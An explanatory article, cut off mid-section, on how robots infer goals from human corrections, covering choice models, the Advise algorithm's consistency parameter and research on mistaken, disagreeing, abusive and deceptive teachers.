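# Trust and consistency in robot learning from conflicting or misleading human corrections

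## How robots learn from corrections, and what they assume about people

Learning from human feedback is a branch of robotics in which people teach a robot a task by reacting to what it does. A person might tell the robot that it has made a mistake, show it a different move, push its arm aside or pick the better of two attempts. Engineers use this approach because many goals are easy for a person to recognise but hard to write in code. A teacher is anyone whose feedback the robot learns from, whether or not they have been trained to teach. A correction is feedback meant to change what the robot does.

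Most methods in this field assume that each teacher tries to convey the intended goal and departs from it only by mistake. This honest-feedback assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, and it may be close to true with one cooperative volunteer in a laboratory. Elsewhere, teachers make mistakes, change their minds, disagree with each other and occasionally mislead the robot on purpose, so researchers have looked for ways to let a robot judge how much to rely on a teacher.

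A household robot that puts cups away might be corrected by three people. Ruth and Daniel live in the house. Ruth wants the cups on the low shelf by the sink, where she can reach them, and Daniel wants them in the high cupboard. A weekend visitor knows neither preference but corrects the robot anyway, sometimes for fun. Robots like this are still rare. Start-ups had begun testing humanoid robots in homes by August 2026, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, but experts expected wide adoption to take years. The teachers may also include people the residents never meet. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), a reporter describes a cleaning robot that staff of the company Tau steered from an office a few miles away. Tau charges little for the service because each cleaning also yields training data.

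### States, actions and a goal the robot cannot see

Researchers usually describe a robot's task with four terms. A state is the situation at one moment, including where the arm and cups are and whether a cup is full. An action is something the robot can do next, such as opening its gripper. A policy describes the robot's behaviour by specifying an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward function assigns numbers to what happens, with higher numbers for better results, and the best policy is the one that yields the most reward over time.

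In textbook reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the robot finds a good policy by trial and error. Nobody has supplied a reward function for Ruth's cups, so the robot has to infer it from her.

A common way to make that inference tractable is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the task. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) use the example of a robot arm carrying a coffee mug to a table, where the features might be the mug's tilt and height. The person knows how much weight each feature has, and the robot has to infer it. The weights differ between people, and one person's weights can change from task to task or even from day to day.

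Suppose Ruth cares about a cup's tilt and its closeness to a laptop on the counter. Each is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and their weights are −4 and −2. If the robot carries the cup with tilt 0.1 and closeness 0.2, the reward is −0.8. With tilt 0.4 and closeness 0.6, it is −2.8. Ruth only sees that the second attempt is worse, and the robot has to infer the weights from her reaction.

### Four kinds of feedback

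The simplest reaction is a right/wrong label. Early systems often turned "right" into a reward of +1 and "wrong" into −1 and let the robot maximise the total. This works badly because a robot can learn to go round in circles that keep earning praise. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) traces this problem through earlier research. A recent review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), says the central theoretical contribution of this line of work is the recognition that human feedback is not a reward in the technical sense. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) instead treats a label as a comment on the action just performed, so "right" means that it was the best action in that state.

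People's feedback on an action can depend on what the learner did earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest path without crossing certain cells. Each dog followed a fixed script, behaving badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds and then taking the same acceptable but roundabout route in the third. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. Their average rating for the first step of the third round was +9.8 when the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 when it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 when it had behaved well. A robot that interprets "right" as "this is the best action" will therefore sometimes learn a mediocre habit from a teacher who only meant "that's better".

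Action advice is more specific, because the teacher names or performs the action that the robot should have taken. DAgger, a widely used method, collects an expert's action at every step, adds it to a growing dataset and retrains the robot on all of it. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, note that DAgger has no model of a mistaken expert. Action advice is still used to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The company Physical Intelligence (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained such a model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts who took over by remote control. The method more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved failures on some of the hardest tasks.

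It is less clear what a takeover means beyond the moment when it happens. If Daniel seizes the controls and straightens a mug, he may be objecting to the tilt, the speed or the route. In *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the person therefore also gives a one-sentence explanation, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model then proposes rules that fit both the sentence and the movement. With five to eight human corrections per task, real robots using this method reached 61.0% task progress, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

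For a long time, engineers treated a physical push as a disturbance, so a robot arm would give way and then return to its plan. Losey and colleagues argued that people push on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong, and that the push is evidence about the reward. In their studies, participants corrected a real seven-joint arm in the middle of a task. They taught it the task and preferred a robot that learned from the pushes.

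In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) assume that a physically corrected movement is better than what the robot was about to do, but not necessarily the best one possible. They tested this interpretation on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the correction with the abandoned plan was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal. The moments before the person stepped in were more useful for predicting corrections, which suggests that the timing of a correction is itself informative.

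The remaining kind of feedback is a choice between two behaviours. The robot shows Ruth two ways of carrying a cup and she picks one. This is easy for her because she doesn't need to know how to perform the task or move the arm, but the robot learns little from her choice. Designers of these methods have often allowed for some error in people's answers. Schmittle and colleagues mention one influential system whose builders assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

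### Reading feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one model can cover all these kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if the teacher never saw a list. Each option corresponds to a robot behaviour, and the teacher is more likely to choose an option whose behaviour earns more reward.

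| Feedback | In the kitchen | Options open to the teacher | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong label | The visitor says "wrong" | "Right" or "wrong" | The behaviour that the teacher expected would have been better |
| Action advice | Daniel steers the gripper to the high cupboard | Every action available in that state | This action leads to more reward in the long run than the others |
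| Physical push | Ruth presses the arm down | Every push she could have given | The path that follows from this push beats the paths from other pushes |
| Choice between two behaviours | Ruth watches two attempts and picks one | The two attempts | The attempt she picked earns more reward |

Formally, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × the reward of the behaviour it stands for). With only two options, A and B, this becomes the logistic choice model:

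P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

R is the reward that the robot attributes to the teacher. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly the teacher's input depends on that reward. Ruth's two carries above differ in reward by 2 points. If β is 1, she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, so she picks the worse one about one time in eight. If β is 0, the probability is 0.5 however large the difference, so she chooses at random. If β is 3, the probability is 0.998. As β grows without limit, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the option she picked must be at least as good as every option she passed over.

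The robot uses the formula in reverse, to infer the goal from people's choices. Suppose it considers two possible goals. Under one, the low shelf is worth 2 points more than the high cupboard; under the other, it is worth 2 points less. The robot starts at 50% for each and takes β to be 1. When Ruth chooses the low shelf, the probability of the low-shelf goal rises to 88%, and when she chooses it again, it rises to 98%. Then Daniel chooses the high cupboard, and it drops back to 88%. If β were 0, none of these choices would have changed the probability. The robot's conclusions therefore depend heavily on β, and some methods estimate it from the feedback itself, for instance from a push.

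The model is still standard, though that does not make it an accurate description of people. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six types of feedback, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons and switching the robot off.

One doubt is whether R should be the sum of the rewards within each clip the teacher sees, as is usual. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that human choices fit better with regret, a measure of how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. The two measures can rank clips differently, because a clip can show sensible decisions that have not yet produced reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that displaying extra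 information, training participants and changing the question each brought people's answers closer to at least one of the models tested. They aimed to make people fit the algorithm better, but the result also means that a robot's estimate of β depends partly on its interface.

### The five parts of the honest-feedback assumption

The honest-feedback assumption combines five claims about a teacher: the teacher knows the task, wants the robot to learn it, makes mistakes at random, has a goal the robot can represent, and shares that goal with the other teachers. Each claim can be false while the others are true, and a method that handles one failure may not help with another.

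Griffith and colleagues are unusually explicit in assuming that the human "knows the right answer" and that noise between human and robot causes any inconsistency. They represent all the noise with one number, C, the probability that a right/wrong label agrees with the best action. In their experiments the teacher was a program working from a list of the best actions in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, so the assumption held by construction. Mehta and Losey (2024), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, likewise assume that the human knows the task and that the robot may not. This assumption fails for the visitor in the kitchen, who does not know where the cups go, so asking the visitor for the same label twice will not help.

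Willingness to teach is harder to see in the equations because it is represented by the sign of β. Researchers normally require β to be zero or more, so the worst teacher they can describe is one who answers at random. A visitor who deliberately sends every cup to the wrong place is worse. Schmittle and colleagues prove that their robot's errors shrink over time, on average, with many kinds of noisy feedback, but the proof assumes that each correction is at least a small step in the right direction, which a prankster's corrections are not. The researchers tested the method in simulated homes, where the teachers were programs all designed to help the robot succeed.

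Even well-meaning people may give answers that differ from what they think. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they learned that a system would be trained on those answers, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach it a norm.

More feedback helps when errors are random, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel, but systematic errors do not cancel. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models, where a fixed β treats every departure from the true reward as uniform noise even though human judgement has predictable biases. In the kitchen example, suppose Ruth wants the low shelf, but from her chair she mistakes one shelf for the other and picks the wrong attempt ten times running. Her feedback is perfectly consistent but always wrong.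 At β = 1, each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong goal by e², about 7.4, so after ten choices the odds are roughly 485 million to one.

A teacher's correction can also be right but impossible for the robot to understand. If the robot's list of features has no entry for laptops, no set of weights expresses "keep away from the laptop", and the robot will attribute Ruth's push to the features it does have. Mehta and Losey avoid a fixed list by training a neural network to represent the reward, but a push may still be ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge and lengthens its path. They placed a cup beside a laptop and tried to teach several models to avoid only the laptop. None of the models learned which object mattered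 from the robot's movements alone. One did when the example showed the laptop moving away while the robot's path stayed fixed. The researchers made these examples themselves, so how well ordinary users would do is unknown. Moving the arm also cannot express some wishes at all, such as "keep the cup away from the laptop", which is about two objects.

A robot assumes the last part, a shared goal, whenever it pools feedback. Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities under a single reward function, R, though each piece can have its own β. Using a single R is reasonable for one person's feedback but wrong for Ruth and Daniel's, even though both are truthful and neither has made a mistake. If each of them chooses three times at β = 1, the choices cancel and the robot returns to 50%, as if nobody had corrected it. It has no way to record that the choices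 show quite well what each of them wants. Jeon and colleagues say that how to combine several people's preferences fairly is an open problem, and they warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

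## Why corrections conflict: mistakes, changed minds, disagreement and deception

Ruth and Daniel's six choices cancelled out because they wanted different things. The robot could have received the same six choices for other reasons. Ruth might have made all six and changed her mind halfway through, or the visitor might have made the last three as a joke. The right response depends on the reason, since the robot should follow Ruth's new wish but ignore the visitor's joke.

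Two corrections, whether from one person or two, conflict when no single goal makes both good advice. A correction can also conflict with other evidence about the task, such as a sensor reading. These conflicts have six main causes.

| Cause | What happens | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The teacher knows the goal but gives a wrong correction by accident | Ruth presses "right" when she means "wrong" |
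| Stable misunderstanding | The teacher has a false belief about the task or the robot and repeats the same error | From her chair, Ruth mistakes one shelf for the other |
| Change of preference | The teacher's goal changes, so old corrections that were once right no longer apply | Ruth's grandson learns to crawl, and she now wants the cups up high |
| Goal outside the robot's model | The goal depends on something the robot does not represent | Ruth wants only chipped cups in the high cupboard, and the robot has no feature for chips |
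| Disagreement | Truthful teachers have different goals | Ruth wants the low shelf and Daniel the high cupboard |
| Deliberate deception | The teacher tries to make the robot learn something other than the intended goal | The visitor sends cups to the wrong place for fun |

Most methods allow for a teacher's random slips, but a stable misunderstanding is harder to handle. The teacher may misunderstand the robot itself. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), five people who taught a robot the Hokey Pokey said its spoken feedback made them believe it understood them well, until it made mistakes.

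When something clears up a teacher's misunderstanding, their feedback changes even though their goal has not. This can easily happen in a classroom. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues, 2025), primary school children taught a small humanoid robot French by marking its answers right or wrong. The researchers chose material the children had not covered in class and gave them a hint button. A child who first accepts the wrong word for "hand" and later rejects it has learned something in between. A robot that stores only the labels cannot distinguish this learning from a change of preference.

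Ruth's rule about chipped cups never changes, but her feedback will look random to a robot that ignores chips, because she will sometimes approve and sometimes reject the same action in what seems to be the same state. She may not realise why the robot isn't learning. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), programmed teachers taught simulated learners, some of which lacked a feature they needed. When those learners showed what they had understood, the teachers did not choose better examples, but they could tell more accurately that the learner was unable to learn the task.

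### Consistency, accuracy and honesty

Consistency is how much a teacher's feedback agrees with itself over time, and accuracy is how often that feedback matches the intended goal. Honesty depends on the teacher's intent, so a robot cannot measure it by counting right and wrong labels.

A liar can be perfectly consistent. For example, a visitor might give 20 corrections that all send the cups to the high cupboard, knowing that they belong on the low shelf. None of these corrections is accurate, but a robot that gives more weight to consistent teachers would give this visitor the most weight possible.

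An honest person can also give conflicting corrections because she changes her mind. For example, Ruth corrects a robot ten times to put cups on the low shelf. Then her grandson starts to crawl, and she corrects it ten times to put them in the high cupboard. Every correction was accurate when she gave it, but half of them contradict the other half. A robot that scored her on consistency over the whole period would rate her no higher than someone who chose between the two places by tossing a coin.

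Scoring Ruth on accuracy causes a similar problem if the robot compares all 20 corrections with her present goal, because ten of them are now wrong. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), a programmed teacher gave right/wrong labels with a fixed error rate. The robot learned the task completely when that rate was below one half, and learning broke down at one half or above. At exactly one half, the labels carried no information about the right behaviour. Ruth's record also has an error rate of one half, but her last ten corrections all show what she wants now. A simple count misses this because it ignores the order of the corrections.

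Honesty is even harder to infer from corrections. If Ruth mistakes one shelf for the other 20 times, she leaves the same record as the visitor, even though she is trying to help.

A record of corrections with a clear pattern can still fit several causes. Suppose a robot has stored six corrections, in the order low, low, low, high, high, high, and expects 10% of corrections to be slips. If the goal was the low shelf throughout, the last three were all slips, and the probability of this record is 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 0.0007. If the goal changed after the third correction, there were no slips, and the probability is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The record is 729 times more likely if the goal changed, so unless the robot initially gave a change a very low probability, it can practically rule out three slips in a row.

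But the probability is also 0.53 if Daniel took over from Ruth after the third correction without the robot noticing. It is the same if the last three cups were chipped, if Ruth had been confusing the shelves until then, or if the visitor had just begun a joke. Because these explanations all give the six corrections the same probability, the record cannot change how likely they are relative to one another, and the robot's conclusion will depend on what it assumed at the start.

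More information about the teacher can help. A robot that recognises voices can tell Daniel from Ruth, and one that asks for reasons may hear about the chips. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot a puzzle game and stated their intention at every step. If the teacher is honest, statements like these can reveal a gap between what the teacher meant and what the robot received.

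### How people give corrections

People's corrections depend on the robot's behaviour as well as on their goal. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a real robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm whenever they thought it was going wrong. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the arm followed a fixed plan. Without intervention, it would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the others.

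People failed to correct 11.3% of the weak robot's impending failures but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot and miss more of its errors. People also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the attempts in which the competent robot was about to succeed, compared with 2.0% for the weak robot. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt.

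The researchers also varied the legibility of the arm's motion, meaning how early an onlooker can tell where the arm is going. Legibility had no significant effect on how often people missed a failure or stepped in unnecessarily, but each of the six conditions had only ten people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Legibility did affect when people made corrections. They corrected the competent robot earlier than the weak one when the arm's motion was legible or simply direct. With legible motion, the competent robot had 16% of its path left when people corrected it, compared with 4% for the weak one.

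These differences matter because some methods treat silence as approval, so a missed correction teaches the robot that a failure was acceptable. Wang and colleagues consider this more harmful than an unnecessary correction, which still reflects what the task requires. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, so early silence may be a less reliable sign of approval. People who pushed harder tended to correct the arm more precisely, but the relationship was weak, so effort is also an imperfect guide to precision.

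A teacher and a robot can disagree about what a piece of feedback refers to. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train a virtual robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Participants used a mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, and they could attach a reward to an object. The instructions described these messages as feedback, and the learning algorithm treated them as rewards for what had just happened. But 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. This made sense only as a hint to use the object next, which the algorithm could not interpret.

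The participants also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average). Most gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some thought praise would help it learn. The researchers also suggest that people may have stopped criticizing Sophie because it did not visibly react. All but one participant still taught it the task.

Later research has found similarly generous feedback. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a real robot trying to move a soft toy. Half of the attempts failed. People gave an average of 1.71 positive labels for every negative one when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 when it had a cute one. The difference between the faces could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Eggers and colleagues also cite earlier work in which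 17% of participants kept praising a program that was playing Tetris very badly.

A generous teacher's "right" is less informative than their "wrong". Suppose a teacher says "right" after 90% of good actions and 60% of bad ones, and "wrong" after the rest. Hearing "right" multiplies the odds that the action was good by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while hearing "wrong" multiplies the odds that it was bad by 0.4/0.1, or 4. A robot that models the teacher with the single parameter C, as Griffith and colleagues do, has to treat both labels as equally reliable.

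### Obstruction and abuse

Some people interfere with robots without meaning to teach them anything. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) defines robot abuse as actions against robots that resemble aggression between people. In one shopping mall, children insulted a robot, repeatedly blocked its path and sometimes kicked and punched it. Researchers interviewed 23 children aged 5 to 9 who had seriously abused the robot. Most had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed the abuse, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

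Adults do similar things. In a field experiment reported in *Too good to be true* (2024), 21 people stole cookies from a robot and nine touched it uninvited. Eight of those nine repeatedly pressed its power button. The experimenters recorded no abuse of the human who took the robot's place in other conditions. When the robot objected, two people quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more. In *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025), visitors to a church kept steering a robot off topic, and one insulted it when it ended the conversation.

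Delivery robots have faced more violence. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd pounding one in Los Angeles and a man trying to throw another off a bridge in Miami. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement, with the caption "Protecting the world from AI." *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the arrest of a retired professor who was protesting peacefully against the robots in her neighbourhood.

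These people were not giving corrections. A kick may express curiosity, boredom or a political view, but it doesn't show where a sandwich or a cup should go. A robot that treats every push as a correction would still look for a goal that explains the kick, and this could affect what it learns.

### When opposition helps a robot learn

Someone who physically opposes a robot can even improve it. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, asked 25 people to make a simulated robot arm fail at grasping, without telling them that it was learning from their actions. Each person worked with one of five objects for about ten minutes. Whenever the arm grasped the object, the participant tried to dislodge it by applying a force in one of six directions. A neural network chose the grasps and learned from a simple score:

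- 0 if the robot failed to grasp the object
- 1 if it grasped the object and kept hold of it
- 1 − α if the person dislodged the object

The constant α sets the penalty for losing the object. If α is 1, a grasp that the person can break scores no better than a failed grasp.

The researchers compared this training with practice alone and with practice against a program that learned to dislodge the object. They tested each trained robot 50 times, applying a random force after each successful grasp. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot still held the object at the end. The last column averages the results for the five people who worked with each object.

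| Object | Practice alone | Against a program | Against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 4 | 38 | 40 |
| T-shape | 34 | 54 | 47 |
| Half-nut | 36 | 38 | 36 |
| Round nut | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| Stick | 18 | 54 | 67 |

Human opposition helped most with the bottle and the stick, which the robot could easily pick up with a poor grip. When it practised alone, it received the maximum score for such grips and was slow to find better ones. The researchers found no significant difference between human opponents and the program, though they had expected people to be more useful. At least one participant stopped using the forces that were difficult for the robot, apparently to help it.

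The participants opposed the robot, but they could not mislead it about its goal, because the simulation determined whether the object was still in the gripper. A successful tug therefore exposed a weak grasp. If the participants had entered the scores themselves and given a 1 for every dropped bottle, the robot would have learned to drop bottles, and more training would have made it better at dropping them.

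The simulation's score is an anchor, meaning evidence about the goal that does not depend on the feedback being judged. Ruth's robot can sense where a cup is, but no sensor can confirm that the cup belongs there, because that depends on what Ruth wants. The visitor can therefore mislead the robot in a way that Duan and colleagues' participants could not.

There is very little direct evidence that people deliberately teach robots the wrong goal. Duan and colleagues' participants were following instructions, and people who attack delivery robots seem to want to stop or damage them. The nearest evidence comes from *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), in which 76 children aged 7 to 9 designed chatbot versions of their own toys and then talked to them. The children mostly tested who the toy was and what it knew. When it did not behave as they expected, they typically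 corrected it, persisted or tested it again. In earlier research that Xiao and colleagues cite, such mismatches sometimes led children to play adversarially with commercial AI toys. But testing a character in conversation is quite different from teaching a robot a task, and nobody seems to have measured how often people deliberately mislead a robot that learns from them.

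## Weighting feedback by one consistency number

A robot can discount a teacher's labels without knowing why some are wrong, as long as it knows how often they are wrong. Griffith and colleagues built the Advise algorithm on this idea in 2013, and researchers were still extending it in 2025. Advise models the teacher with a single number, C, the probability that a right/wrong label agrees with the best action.

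### From labels to a policy

For every action in every state, the robot subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones. The result is Δ. If the action was equally likely to be good or bad before any labels arrived, the probability that it is good is:

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose a teacher has called an action right three times and wrong once, so Δ is 2. If C is 0.8, the probability that the action is good is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. If C is 0.55, the probability is 0.60. Each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same factor. The factor is 4 when C is 0.8 and about 1.2 when C is 0.55. When C is 0.5 the factor is 1, so the labels don't change the odds.

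Only the difference between the two counts matters. A record of 51 "right" and 49 "wrong" also gives a Δ of 2, and therefore 0.94 at C = 0.8, although a teacher who is right 80% of the time would almost never produce such an even split. The split suggests that C is wrong, but a robot with a fixed C cannot use that evidence to correct it.

Advise assumes the robot is also learning from a task reward. It multiplies the policy from the labels by the policy from the reward, then rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose Pac-Man can go left or right, and the policy it has learned from the reward so far favours right by 70% to 30%. Going left has a Δ of 2 and going right has no labels. With C at 0.8, the labels favour left by 16 to 1 and the combined policy goes left 87% of the time. With C at 0.55, it goes left only 39% of the time.

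The robot's estimate can depend heavily on C. If a teacher is right only 20% of the time, ten labels on the best action will typically include two "right" and eight "wrong", so Δ is −6. A robot that assumes C = 0.8 gives this action a probability of about 0.0002, and its own experience would have to favour the action by 4,096 to 1 to make the odds even. A robot that uses C = 0.2 gives the same action a probability of 0.9998, because "wrong" from this teacher is evidence that the action is good.

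### Tests in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The Pac-Man game had a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and the Frogger game had a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. Winning added 500 points and losing subtracted 500. Because the teacher was a program, the researchers could set how often it gave a label and how often the label was correct.

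They compared Advise with three methods that convert labels into numerical rewards. The best of the three was action biasing, which adds a bonus or penalty to an action's estimated value when the robot chooses what to do. The table gives the total reward over 300 games, scaled so that 0 matches learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible.

| Condition | Actions labelled | C | Pac-Man, Advise | Pac-Man, action biasing | Frogger, Advise | Frogger, action biasing |
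|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Infrequent | 10% | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Moderate | 50% | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Unreliable | 100% | 0.55 | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

(The original table prints the settings for the infrequent and unreliable conditions the wrong way round. The settings here follow the paper's text and graphs.)

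When labels were barely better than chance, Advise did about as well as it did with no feedback. Action biasing did much worse than no feedback in Pac-Man, and control sharing, which sometimes chooses actions from the feedback alone, scored −2.87. C was therefore useful here mainly as protection against bad labels.

Advise had an advantage in the comparison because it received the true value of C in every condition, while the other methods kept settings tuned for ideal feedback. When the researchers varied the size of action biasing's bonus, large bonuses worked well with moderate feedback and badly with unreliable feedback. The right bonus also depends on the size of the task, whereas C depends only on the teacher. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, while the other three methods had almost no effect.

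The researchers also ran Advise with C set to 0.55, 0.8 and 1.0 when the true value was 0.8. At 0.55 the robot learned about as slowly as it did without feedback. At 1.0 it learned faster than with the correct value, which is surprising because a single net label then settles whether an action is good. Repeated labels probably explain this result. If a teacher is right 80% of the time, the majority of five labels on an action is right 94% of the time, so overconfidence does little harm in states that the robot visits often. In a state with only one label, the robot would treat that label as certain even though it would be wrong 20% of the time.

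Griffith and colleagues recommend using the closest overestimate of C but warn that overestimating can produce a worse policy when feedback is rare. They tested only a teacher who was usually right. With the teacher who is right 20% of the time, any assumed value above 0.5 makes the labels count against the best action, and higher values make them count against it more heavily.

### What C measures

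Griffith and colleagues call C the consistency of feedback, but it measures how often a teacher's labels agree with the best action, not how often they agree with each other. If a teacher makes each error independently, two labels on the same action agree with probability C² + (1 − C)², which is 0.68 whether C is 0.8 or 0.2. A teacher who always misjudges the same fifth of all actions always agrees with herself, but her C is still 0.8.

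Griffith and colleagues assume that errors come only from noise between teacher and robot. Such noise could explain a C of 0.8, but to produce a C of 0.2 it would have to swap the two labels most of the time. A lying or confused teacher is a more natural explanation, and the mathematics is the same for both if the teacher's errors are independent.

Real people's errors may not be independent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined feedback from 50 people on three games and found that they gave very different scores at different moments to behaviour that looked nearly identical. Some of this variation may be random, but the virtual dog experiment showed that people also rate improvement, so their errors then depend on what the robot did before.

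C also depends on what counts as the best action. In Pac-Man and Frogger, some states had several equally good moves, so Griffith and colleagues subtracted 10 points from all but one of them so that only one was best. In an ordinary game, a person who approved one of the other moves would lower their C without making a mistake.

This mattered when people replaced the program. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 volunteers watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers set C to 0.7 for everyone rather than estimating it, then trained simulated players on each person's labels. For comparison, a program that knew one winning strategy labelled the same games.

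| Source of labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The program was not the better teacher the researchers had expected, because it rejected good moves that differed from its own strategy, while people approved several ways of winning. Measuring people's C against the program's list of best actions would have understated how useful their labels were.

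The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time, and Advise ignores silence. Counting silence as approval improved learning, even when the researchers had told them that the player would take silence as a sign it could have done better. Cederborg and colleagues are cautious about this result because the recorded moves were better than random ones, so approving all of them would also have helped.

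The study shows that Advise can work with human labels and a rough guess at C. It doesn't show how well the method works with a poor or hostile teacher, since the volunteers were trying to help. They also rated recordings, so they never saw a learner respond to their feedback. Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again, which would break the assumption that errors are independent. At C = 0.7, making the same mistake five times gives odds of 69 to 1 in favour of the wrong conclusion.

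### When no state occurs twice

Advise keeps a separate count for every action in every state. This is practical on a small grid, but a robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, and the arm may never be in exactly the same position twice. Around 2020, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz introduced Deep Policy Shaping in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*. It replaces the counts with a neural network that predicts how likely each action is to be good, including in states where the teacher has given no feedback.

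They built C into the error that the network learns to reduce. If the network gives an action a probability y of being good and the teacher says "right", the error is:

−log(y × C + (1 − y) × (1 − C))

Suppose y is 0.1. If C is 1, the error is 2.3, so the label pushes the network strongly towards changing its prediction. If C is 0.8, the error is 1.3. If C is 0.5, the error is 0.7 whatever the network predicts, so the label has no effect on training. If C is below 0.5, the network lowers its error by moving its prediction away from the label.

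Wei and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with two joints, using a trained program as the teacher. They made 100%, 75% or 60% of its labels correct and set C to match. Across 100 randomly chosen configurations, the arm's total reward was 16% higher than without feedback when all the labels were correct. It was 4% higher at 75% and 2% lower at 60%, but neither difference was statistically significant. At 60%, a competing method that did not use C did significantly worse than no feedback. As in Pac-Man, knowing C was more useful for limiting the damage from poor labels than for extracting information from them. They left tests with people for future work.

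### Learning C from the labels

Advise needs C in advance, but nobody can supply it for a weekend visitor. Griffith and colleagues suggested that a robot should estimate C while learning. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) extended Advise to do this, with a separate C for each teacher. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) then tested the approach in Pac-Man.

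Their robot starts with C = 0.5 and repeats two steps. It uses the task reward and the labels to calculate P, the probability that an action is the best one. Then it updates C to the share of labels that it expects were correct:

C = (P × number of "right" labels + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" labels) / total labels

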